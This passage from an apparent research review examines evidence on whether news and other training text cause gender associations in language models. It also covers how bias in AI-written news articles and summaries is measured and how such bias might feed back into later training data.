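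They then asked six models whether men or women were more likely to be in each place, and compared the probabilities of the two answers. If the models had reproduced the corpus's associations, all six should have linked women with private places. Only Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, clearly did, and even that result is ambiguous because it also leaned towards women in public places, though less strongly.

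The models agreed much more about particular rooms. They linked women with the kitchen, the children's room and the walk-in closet, and men with the garage, the game room and the yard. Su and colleagues found the same pairings in two reward models, programs that score a model's answers during later training. Each reward model chose women for nine of the 19 private places and men for ten. Both chose women for the laundry room but also for the study, and both chose men for the living room. It is therefore too coarse to say that these models link women with the home.

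Su and colleagues also conclude that models greatly exaggerate real differences. For example, 72% of women and 52% of men in a Chicago survey had used professional salon services. For such places, the models give the less common gender a probability near zero. But the models were asked who is *more likely* to be there. The correct answer is "women" whether they are 58% of the customers or 99%, so a model that always gives that answer has not exaggerated the difference.

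The comparison with C4 is also loose, because none of the six models was trained on C4 alone. Su and colleagues describe their results as trends, not proof of cause.

### Giving the same model different text

Training identical models on different corpora is a better test, because differences between the models can then come only from the text or from chance. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* with BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They used four sizes of BERT, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, and trained one version of each on Wikipedia, one on Common Crawl (a huge collection of web pages), and one on both.

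Ali and colleagues measured gender associations with sentences such as "she is a nurse" for 28 professions. They compared how much each profession raised the probability of "she" with how much it raised the probability of "he". Models trained on Wikipedia showed more gender stereotyping as they grew larger, whereas models trained on Common Crawl became more toxic. Male pronouns were also more common in Wikipedia's articles about occupations, which may explain the stereotyping in the Wikipedia models.

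Volunteers edit and moderate Wikipedia, so careful editing evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning stereotypes. This is relevant to newspapers, which are also edited, but Ali and colleagues did not train a model on news.

In *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021) fine-tuned five language models, including BERT, on articles from five news outlets: the New Yorker, the Guardian, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. They used a separate copy of each model for each outlet and trained it on 4,354 of that outlet's articles. Each copy went through its articles only once.

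To find out what had changed, they had the models complete questions such as "Why are women so ...?" They ranked the completions by comparing two probabilities, one with the group named and one with the group left blank:

> typicality = log [ P(word, given "women") ÷ P(word, given a blank) ]

This works like PMI. A word such as "good" may be a likely completion for every group and so score near zero, while a word that is much more likely for women gets a high score.

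Fine-tuning on news changed the models' associations with gender, among others. After fine-tuning on Fox News, RoBERTa's top completions for women no longer included "interesting" and "equal", but now included "late", "insecure" and "entitled". BERT began to describe black women as "violent" after fine-tuning on Fox News or Breitbart, but not on the other three outlets. Choenni and colleagues also scored the emotions that each model's completions expressed towards different groups. The scores of the BERT versions fine-tuned on the Guardian and on Fox News were less similar for gender groups than for age groups.

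The changes extended beyond gender. RoBERTa's completions for the police included "cold", "unreliable" and "inept" after training on New Yorker articles, and "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after Fox News articles. Some shifts appeared after only about a thousand articles.

This is the most direct evidence that news can change what a language model associates with women, but it is weak. Choenni and colleagues picked out a few interesting examples and warn against drawing hard conclusions about the newspapers from them. None of the examples about women concerns career or family. The study also did not test whether fine-tuning on articles about another subject, such as cookery, would change the completions just as much.

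Choenni and colleagues' own results suggest that some of the changes are noise. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 10%, 25% and 50% of the articles, less text did not always produce smaller changes. If a model were learning what an outlet's articles imply about women, it should usually change less after about 435 articles than after 4,354. Counting the words each outlet uses about women would help to show whether "insecure" and "entitled" came from its articles.

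### Removing articles and training again

The strongest experiment on news text used word embeddings instead of a language model. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet et al., 2018) estimates how much each of 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 contributes to a WEAT score. The score measures whether science words such as "physics" and "astronomy" are closer to male words than arts words such as "poetry" and "dance" are.

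The obvious method is to delete one article, train a new embedding and see how far the score moves. That would take 1.4 million training runs, and the effect of one article would disappear in the random variation between runs. Brunet and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

1. They trained a GloVe embedding from its table of word-pair counts.
2. They subtracted one article's counts from the table.
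3. They calculated approximately how the vectors of the 32 test words would move to fit the new table, while holding the rest of the embedding fixed.
4. They recalculated the WEAT score. The difference was their estimate of the article's contribution.

They repeated steps 2 to 4 for every article and ranked the articles by their estimated contributions. To check the estimates, they deleted articles from the top and bottom of the ranking in batches of 100 to 10,000 and trained five new embeddings after each deletion. The estimated and actual scores agreed almost perfectly (r² = 0.995).

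The original score was 1.14, which means that science was clearly closer to men. Deleting the 1,000 articles that contributed most, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the association. Deleting 10,000 articles at random had no significant effect. Brunet and colleagues made the ranking for GloVe, but it also worked for word2vec, where deleting the top 10,000 articles cut the score from 1.35 to 0.11.

Most of the influential articles affected the score in the direction one would expect. Those that raised it included obituaries of male astronomers and a report on the election of 60 members, nearly all men, to the Academy of Sciences. Those that lowered it included interviews with female doctors and scientists. The article with the second-largest lowering effect was about the obstacles women face in astronomy, so a report on discrimination reduced the newspaper's measured bias. The obituaries may have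 been entirely fair even though they raised the score.

Brunet and colleagues note that many of the influential articles contain "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words on the test's lists, and that a few articles can easily move a rare word's vector. The reversal therefore depends partly on the choice of test words. Deleting 1,000 articles didn't remove the *Times*'s wider association between men and science, and reversing the result might have taken far more deletions if the list had left out "astronomy".

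Some of the influential articles contained none of the science or arts words, only related ones. A word can pick up an association through related words, so software that searches only for sentences with both "she" and "physics" would miss part of the cause. In a smaller experiment on a simplified version of Wikipedia, deleting ten articles chosen by a count-based method lowered the score by 4%, while deleting ten chosen by Brunet and colleagues' method lowered it by 40%.

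That is a reason to be cautious about the balanced *taz* corpus, because the number of men in an article may not predict well how much the article affects an association. The team balanced the corpus by deleting articles that mention only men, but trained no model.

The experiment shows that specific news articles cause software trained on them to learn an association. It does not show whether the same holds for career and family words, or whether removing a few articles from the trillions of tokens used to train a language model would change the model's behavior.

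### Swapping the pronouns

Swapping "he" for "she" in an article changes only the gender, while deleting the article also removes its topic and style. Researchers have swapped pronouns in the training text of language models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, at many points during training. They can go back to a checkpoint, change the text that comes next, and continue training from there.

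*Pythia* (2023) introduced a family of language models and tested how changing the pronouns in their training text affected them. The models were trained on the Pile, a large general corpus, so this was not a test of news. For models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the paper repeated the last 7% of training on the same documents in the same order, but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, it also repeated the last 21% in this way.

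One test was WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotypically male and female jobs. *Pythia* adapted it to measure how often a model gave the stereotyped pronoun a higher probability than the alternative. This rate fell for every size of model, and the model with 6.9 billion parameters went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. A second test, which compares more and less stereotyped versions of a sentence, also showed a drop, although its results were noisy. The models lost little of their general language ability.

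This is strong evidence that pronouns in the training text cause part of a model's bias, because the two versions of each model differed in nothing else. But a model trained for billions of words on text with only feminine pronouns may favour "she" for everyone. If half the test jobs are stereotypically male and half female, a model that always chose "she" would score 50%, the same as a model with no stereotypes. Part of the drop could therefore come from a general shift towards "she" rather than a weaker link between particular jobs and genders.

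Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, designed a more precise version for OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, again with general text instead of news. They used WinoBias in its original form, in which a sentence names two people and the model has to say which one a pronoun refers to. An invented example is:

> The lawyer phoned the secretary because she needed the file.

In context, "she" refers to the lawyer, but a model that links lawyers with men may answer "the secretary". The same model would answer correctly if the pronoun were "he". Nadkarni and colleagues measure bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences with the stereotyped pronoun and the same sentences with the pronoun swapped. Because the sentence already contains the pronoun, a general preference for "she" would not produce a good score.

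They selected the sentence pairs that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one, then found the training documents that mentioned the jobs in these pairs. In separate experiments, they changed "he" to "she" in documents that mentioned male-dominated jobs and "she" to "he" in documents that mentioned female-dominated ones. They checked only that the pronoun and the job were in the same document, not that the pronoun referred to the person with the job.

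After the models were retrained on a short stretch of altered text, the gap in accuracy narrowed for both kinds of job, in both the one-billion-parameter and the seven-billion-parameter model. The smaller model started with the larger gap, and its gap narrowed more. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each run three times and compared it with runs on the original text. These checks matter because even identical training runs gave slightly different results, and sentence pairs chosen for an extreme result tend to look less extreme the next time.

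Nadkarni and colleagues say that the words they changed were not the only cause of the bias. In a parallel experiment on facts, they replaced the documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", shortly before the model learned it. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the level of a simple guessing rule. It dropped to that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned either word, which was 17% to 44% of the text. Gender associations probably also come from a wide range of documents, including earlier ones and ones that never mention the job.

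In the two experiments on pronouns, the changes came at different stages of training, at the end in *Pythia* and much earlier in Nadkarni and colleagues' work. Neither experiment shows how long an early change would last once the model went back to training on ordinary text.

Swapping gendered words can also reduce a model's bias. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, continued to train BERT and similar models on text that they had balanced in this way. They scored the gap between the probabilities of paired words in sentences about professions. BERT's score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08, and its score for "his" and "her" from 2.51 to 0.36. Such large drops show that new text can easily change these associations, but they don't show where the associations came from, because new text could overwrite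 them whatever their source.

### Where models depart from their text

Several results suggest that counting words in newspapers is not enough to predict which gender associations a model learns from them, because models do not simply repeat the gender associated with each word in their training text.

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of speech translation, *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025). An Italian translation of "I have become a student" has to use either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine) for "become". Conti and colleagues studied models that translate speech into Spanish, French and Italian, and counted how often the feminine and masculine forms occurred in the training corpus, which consists of TED talks rather than news. On average, about 70% of the occurrences were masculine.

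In the main model Conti and colleagues studied, 85% to 92% of the feminine forms were the rarer form of that word in the training text, so a model that always chose the more common form would produce few feminine forms. They conclude that the models learn that masculine forms are generally more common, and don't learn a separate pattern for each word.

The result is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the model had access to the speaker's voice. When a woman says "I have become a student", the feminine form is correct however rare it is. The masculine form was also more common for nine in ten of the words, so almost any feminine translation had to use the rarer form. Grouping the words by which form was more common gives a fairer test. The table adds up Conti and colleagues' counts for the three languages.

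| More common form in the training text | Words translated | Translated as feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 109 | 53% |
| Masculine | 1,043 | 42% |

The model chose the feminine form somewhat more often for words that are usually feminine in its training text. The difference is about what a small effect of the text on individual words would produce, but it could also be chance, since the group of usually feminine words is small and the same sentences probably appear in more than one language. When Conti and colleagues removed the sound and used only the part of the model that writes the translation, it strongly favoured masculine forms. A model can evidently learn a general preference from its text and still override it when it has other information.

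Fine-tuning can reverse the lean toward men. In the example answers used to train OLMo 7B SFT, 61% of associations with jobs were male and 39% were female. The Instruct model was later trained on answers labelled as better or worse. Both sets leaned male, but the better answers did so less. Men outnumbered women in the training text at every stage, yet the final model wrote more about women. Thaler and colleagues suggest this happened because the model was trained away from the worse answers, which were more stereotyped.

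Models trained on the same text can also differ from one another. RoBERTa and BART share training text that includes a large collection of news from Common Crawl. Choenni and colleagues compared the emotions that the two models' completions expressed towards social groups and found a correlation of only 0.44, though this was the highest among the models they compared. Smaller and larger versions of the same model showed little or no correlation, despite sharing training text. These emotion scores are probably noisy, and they cover many groups besides men and women. Still, word counts from newspapers are unlikely to predict any particular model's behaviour exactly.

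### The experiment these studies leave out

The studies cover different parts of the question, and none of them covers all of it.

| Study | Was the text news? | Was it a language model? | What did it measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and colleagues | No, general text | Yes | Occupations, including "homemaker" |
| Su and colleagues | No, web text | Yes | Private and public places |
| Ali and colleagues | No, Wikipedia and web text | Yes | Occupations |
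| Choenni and colleagues | Yes, five outlets | Yes | Completions about social groups |
| Brunet and colleagues | Yes, the New York Times | No, word embeddings | Science and arts |
| *Pythia* | No, general text | Yes | Occupations, general stereotypes |
| Nadkarni and colleagues | No, general text | Yes | Occupations |

The missing experiment would change only the news in a language model's training text and then measure career and family associations. Nadkarni and colleagues' method could be adapted to do this:

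1. Choose a stretch of an open model's training text and identify the documents that came from newspapers by their web addresses.
2. Swap the pronouns in the news documents that mention career or family words, and continue training on the altered text.
3. In a separate run from the same checkpoint, swap the same number of pronouns in documents that mention those words but are not news.
4. Train a third version on the original text, and repeat all three several times to measure the random variation.

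If the second step changed the model more than the third, a sentence from a newspaper would have more influence than a sentence from elsewhere. If the two steps had the same effect, news would matter only in proportion to its share of the training text. That share differs between models, so the result for one model might not apply to another.

Researchers should also measure men's and women's associations separately, since a single WEAT score combines them, and check whether the model has simply started to write "she" more often everywhere.

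A cheaper experiment would follow Ali and colleagues and train small models from scratch. One set could be trained on a newspaper archive, a second on the same archive with its pronouns swapped, and a third on an equal amount of Wikipedia text. The *taz* corpus would suit this because a balanced version already exists, and comparing models trained on the two versions would show whether balancing has any effect. The corpus is far smaller than a commercial model's training text, but Brunet and colleagues found clear effects in an archive of similar size.

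Another test would be to train a separate language model on each decade of the Dutch newspapers. If the models showed the same shift of money words towards men as the embeddings did, that would be good evidence that they learned it from the articles, because a bias built into the software would be the same in every decade.

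## Measuring gender associations in news written or summarised by AI

A newsroom that uses AI needs to know which gender associations appear in the model's writing, whatever their source. Analysts can measure them by giving the model a news task and applying the methods they use on newspapers to its output. In one design, the model writes an article from a real headline, and the analyst compares it with the article the newspaper printed under that headline. In another, the model summarises articles that differ only in whether the people in them are men or women.

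### Articles written from real headlines

Fang, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Bias of AI-generated content*, had seven models write an article for each headline from 4,860 New York Times and 3,769 Reuters articles. They chose articles from December 2022 to April 2023 so that the models would not have seen the originals in training. The models ranged from Grover, a 2019 program built to write news, to the first ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA-7B, so the results come from models that are now outdated.

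Fang and colleagues calculated women's share of the gendered words in each original article and in the model's version. If the original has six female and four male words (60%) and the model's version has three and seven (30%), the difference is 30 percentage points. The average difference, regardless of direction, was 15.4 points for ChatGPT and 32.0 for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Women's share was lower than in the original in 56% to 74% of articles, depending on the model, and they concluded that every model showed "notable discrimination" against women.

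The figures of 56% to 74% are based only on originals that contained female words, which biases the result. Suppose a headline about rents doesn't specify who appears in the story, and the journalist and the model each toss a coin to choose a man or a woman. When the journalist has chosen a woman, the model will choose a man half the time. Women's share therefore falls in 50% of these articles and never rises, though neither the journalist nor the model favours men. The figures leave out the originals about men, where women's share could rise but not fall.

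The net change is a fairer measure, and it can be calculated from the published figures. Women's share changed by an average of 15.36 points, up or down, across ChatGPT's 3,594 articles, a total of 55,204 points. It fell in 1,158 of them by an average of 24.50 points, a total of 28,371. The remaining 26,833 points must be rises, so the net change is about −1,538 points, or −0.4 per article. The table gives the same calculation for every model, and for the share of topics that Fang and colleagues associated with women. The calculation assumes that their averages and their counts of falls cover the same articles.

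| Model | Average change in word share, either direction | Net change in women's share of words | Net change in women's share of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 24.1 points | −7.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | 32.0 | −1.0 | −7.1 |
| GPT-3-curie | 18.6 | +1.2 | +8.9 |
| GPT-3-davinci | 16.9 | −0.7 | +6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 15.4 | −0.4 | +10.7 |
| Cohere | 19.7 | −0.4 | +4.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 23.0 | −0.4 | +2.6 |

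Only Grover clearly used fewer words for women than the journalists did. The other six models changed women's share of these words by about a percentage point or less, which could be chance. Five of the seven moved towards women's topics, but that isn't necessarily an improvement, since those topics may include family life. The sentiment scores don't show much hostility towards women. When the original article had sentences about women, ChatGPT's version was more negative about women 39.5% of the time. Only GPT-2 was more negative over half the time (51.3%).

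The large differences in the first column probably come mostly from chance. A short article may contain only four gendered words, so changing one moves the share by 25 points. Two reporters given the same headline would also quote different people. Comparing two human articles on the same event, one from each news organisation, would show how much of a 15-point difference is normal, but this control is missing.

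Fang and colleagues point out that the original articles used far more male than female words, so a net change near zero means that a model kept roughly the same imbalance. They also note that real headlines determine what the model writes about, so their study tests how a model tells a story but not which stories it would choose. It also doesn't test career and family words, though an analyst could easily calculate the log-odds ratio, or the power and agency scores, for the same output.

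The prompt can matter more than the model's default behaviour. Fang and colleagues also told the models to write as a journalist who believes in androcentrism, the view that puts men at the centre. ChatGPT refused 89% of these requests. When it complied, the proportion of its articles with a smaller share of women's topics than the original rose from 26% to 60%, while the other models changed by about five points at most. ChatGPT followed instructions better than the others, including bad ones. (The 60% comes from the few requests it accepted, which may not be typical.)

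Another approach is to train the model on an outlet's own reporting first. *Beyond the Byline*, from the University of Florida, describes a comparison of human and machine-written news that used 2,000 CNN and Fox News transcripts about abortion and immigration, with GPT-2 models trained on samples of 500. The machine-written news was not necessarily more biased than the human news. GPT-2 is a very old model, though, and both topics involve women or families unusually often.

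Newer studies use similar designs to look for political slant. Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, paired real articles with generated ones and found a consistent political bias in instruction-tuned models, which differed markedly from base models. Yoo and Shin, in *Fair or Framed?*, analysed 10,850 articles from seven models and found that a left-leaning bias persisted. Both collections could be reused to measure gender associations. Until someone does that with current models, the figures from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to what a newsroom would get today.

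### Summaries of articles with the genders swapped

Summarising an article leaves a model less room for bias than writing one does, because the article supplies the people and the facts, but it also makes the model's bias harder to separate from the journalist's. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, examined two collections of articles that researchers often use to train and test summarisers, one from CNN and the Daily Mail and one from the BBC. Male words made up 74% of the gendered words in the BBC articles and either 62% or 66% in the CNN and Daily Mail articles (the paper gives both figures).

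The articles also differed in subject. Steen and Markert divided each collection into articles with more male words and articles with more female words, then compared the rest of the vocabulary using log-odds z-scores. "League", "season" and "club" were more typical of the first group, and "husband", "children" and "parents" of the second. They merged paired words such as "mother" and "father" before counting, so the result does not depend on "mother" being female by definition. This is good evidence that British and American news associates women with family, although much of the contrast is with sport rather than with careers or power.

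A summariser that copied these articles perfectly would therefore look biased. To show how misleading this can be, Steen and Markert wrote four simple programs. One picks three sentences at random and another takes the first three. A third picks one sentence from a family story, six from a sports story and three from anything else. The last is deliberately sexist: it picks the sentences with the most male words from sports stories and those with the most female words from family stories. These are their scores on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where 0 means no bias:

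| Program | Compared with equal shares | Compared with the source articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| First three sentences | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Length depends on topic | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Deliberately sexist | 0.02 | 0.10 |

When summaries are measured against equal shares of male and female words, the sexist program looks the fairest. This is because it adds many women to the summaries of family stories and has few to remove from the sports stories, where only 14% of the gendered words were female to begin with. Comparing the summaries with their source articles helps, but the program that only varies the length still scores worse than the sexist one.

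Steen and Markert addressed this by changing the articles. They took 683 newswire articles in which human annotators had already marked who each name and pronoun refers to, so they didn't need coreference software. They replaced first names, pronouns and titles, and left everything else unchanged, including surnames. For example, a "Mr Smith" who runs a bank could become a "Ms Smith" who runs the same bank. They made 20 versions of each article, 13,660 in all. In one set, half the people in each article were women. In another, everyone in an article had the same gender.

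They then had seven systems summarise the articles: four older programs built for summarising (versions of BART and Pegasus) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. The main measure was whether a woman in the article was as likely as a man to appear in the summary:

> inclusion bias = [ p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁) ] ÷ [ p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂) ] − 1

Here p₁ is the chance that the summary includes a person of the gender it favours, and p₂ is the chance for the other gender. If summaries include 51% of the men and 50% of the women, the score is 0.04. That was the highest score of any system. When Steen and Markert told the middle-sized Llama 2 model to focus on women, its score rose to 0.71, so the test can detect bias.

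The null result on inclusion is convincing, but it may not extend to harder tasks. News articles put the most important facts first, so a summariser that mostly repeats the opening sentences makes few choices that could favour anyone. Summarising twenty articles about an election would involve many more choices about whom to leave out.

The systems did show a bias when they added people who were not in the article. Between 81% and 94% of the added people whose gender the researchers could identify were men. Many were politicians of the period, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Richard Nixon. This is partly a result of the test, which used software to change names in the articles. If the software renamed Gorbachev "Linda Gorbachev", a model that had memorised the real name might still write "Mikhail". But changing the surnames as well made only a limited difference, and the older systems also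 credited articles to CNN and BBC contributors, mostly men, who had nothing to do with them.

Some systems invented people much less often than others. The largest Llama 2 model added about 2 people of identifiable gender per 100 summaries, and the version of BART trained on BBC summaries added about 12. A model that invents fewer people will add fewer men, so improving accuracy should also reduce this kind of bias.

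The same version of BART presented women in powerful posts as exceptional. Its summaries included "first woman" 12 times and "first female" 11 times, against one "first man" and no "first male". One summary called an executive the company's first female executive, though the article did not say so. The other systems showed no similar pattern, and 23 cases in thousands of summaries is very few. But counting the men and women mentioned would miss this kind of portrayal, because the woman is present and has the job.

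To look for subtler differences, Steen and Markert removed the names and pronouns from the summaries and tested whether the remaining words revealed the gender of the people in the article. Guesses were correct about 62% of the time for the worst BART version and 52% to 55% of the time for the Llama 2 models, where 50% would mean no difference. Summaries about men and women did not differ meaningfully in an automatic quality check.

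### Stories without a source text

Open-ended writing leaves more of the content up to the model. UNESCO's *Bias Against Women and Girls in Large Language Models* (March 2024) tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. According to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), the models often associated women with "home", "family" and "children", and male names with "business", "executive", "salary" and "career". One model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men.

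All seven of those words are on the WEAT's career and family lists, so UNESCO's researchers probably tested associations with words they had already chosen, as Caliskan and colleagues did with embeddings. The stories are better evidence of what a model writes unprompted. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study shows generative AI likely to propagate negative stereotypes* (2024) reports that "decided" was typical of Llama 2's stories about men and "husband" of its stories about women. These words closely fit the claim about decisions and family, but "decided" is common in adventure stories, where the hero may only be deciding to enter a cave, and "husband" appears mostly with women because of what it means.

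NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* reports that GPT-3.5 was less biased than the other two models UNESCO tested. A model can write about women more often and still stereotype jobs by gender. The instruction-tuned OLMo model wrote mostly about women, even in management jobs, but kept much the same ranking of occupations by gender.

Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models in German, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. All eight reproduced stereotypes both when answering questions and when writing freely. One set of questions names a man and a woman who have both missed a lot of work, and asks whose job is suffering because of family obligations. With no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. They scored the answers like this:

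> score = (1 − accuracy) × [ 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name someone) − 1 ]

A score of 0 means no lean towards the stereotype, and 1 means that the model always gives the stereotyped answer. All eight models leaned towards the stereotype, and the highest score was 0.14. A model that rarely guesses but usually follows the stereotype when it does can get the same score as one that always guesses and is only slightly biased. For example, a model that names someone in 20 questions out of 100 and follows the stereotype in 17 of them scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and so does a model that names someone every time and follows the stereotype in 57 cases.

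When Gnadt and colleagues added a sentence that settled the question, the models became more accurate and less biased. This is the clearest evidence that bias differs between open-ended tasks and tasks tied to a source, because the same models answered both kinds of question. It also agrees with the summaries, where the bias appeared mostly in details the models invented.

A source text cannot guide a model on details the text leaves out. Stanford (2025) describes a study in Nature in which ChatGPT wrote CVs that presented women as younger and less experienced than men, even when it was given the same initial information. The task is similar when a reporter gives a model three facts about a new chief executive and asks for a 600-word profile, so the profile will probably contain more stereotyping than a summary of a finished article would.

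### Where UN Women's 2026 figures come from

UN Women's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* (2026) states that language models "consistently" link women with the same three home and family words, and men with the same four career words. Global Issues published the text under the same title on 23 June, ahead of two UN meetings on AI in Geneva in July. A month later, Open Magazine's *AI Isn't Neutral* presented the findings as a new report about the models behind tools like ChatGPT and Gemini.

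The UN Women text describes no new tests. Its seven words are the same as those in the 2024 coverage of UNESCO's study, and UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development* attributes nearly the same list to that study. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* also credits UNESCO with the text's figure that about 20% of sentence completions were sexist or misogynistic. UN Women's *Artificial intelligence and gender equality* acknowledges that the figure that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias comes from Berkeley Haas, a business school.

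The 2026 text is therefore not evidence about 2026 models, and UNESCO tested no version of Gemini. "Consistently" is also too strong, because the three models differed from one another. UN Women calls the results the predictable output of systems trained on decades of unequal representation. That may well be right, but UNESCO's tests measured what the models wrote, and confirming the cause would take experiments on the training text.

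### AI-written news as training data

If newspapers publish articles written by a model, and developers later train a new model on them, any bias the first model added becomes part of the new model's training text. In *When AI Met Gender*, Seo and Chung describe this kind of self-reinforcing cycle in their theory of how AI affects the labour market, but they don't measure it.

How much the cycle matters depends on two quantities. One is a, the proportion of the training text that AI wrote. The other is b, the number of points by which a model's output differs from its training text. Suppose that women's share of the people in human-written news stays the same, and that each new model trains on a fresh mixture of human and AI-written articles:

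> next share = (1 − a) × human share + a × (current share + b)

After many rounds, women's share settles at the human share plus b × a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the fraction of text written by AI and b is each model's shift in women's share. Suppose the human share is 26%, the Global Media Monitoring Project's figure, and each model lowers women's share by 7 points, about as Grover did with words. The share then settles at about 24% if AI writes 20% of the text and 19% if it writes half. With ChatGPT's shift of −0.4 points, it would settle at 25.6% if AI wrote half the text. A model that over-represents women would raise the share.

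The formula doesn't account for journalists editing what models write, developers filtering the training text and then adjusting the model's behaviour, or b varying from one model to the next. It still shows that a small bias doesn't grow without limit as long as enough of the text comes from people. Career and family associations could change differently from women's share, because a model could keep the number of women constant while placing more of them in stories about home.

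Both quantities are hard to find for news. UN Women reports that 88% of advertising and media agencies in the UK use generative AI in some form, but that figure does not measure the proportion of published news that a model wrote. A single model's output gives an estimate of b for that model only. Choenni and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that a few thousand articles can change a model's associations, so it is plausible that AI-written articles would do so too.

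A direct test would start with a newspaper archive divided by year. Researchers would train a small model on the first year, have it write articles from the second year's headlines, and replace a fixed proportion of the real second-year articles with them. They would train the next model on that mixture and repeat this for several years. A parallel series trained only on the real articles would show how much of the change came from the newspaper. Repeating the experiment with different proportions of AI text would test whether the associations settle, as the formula predicts.
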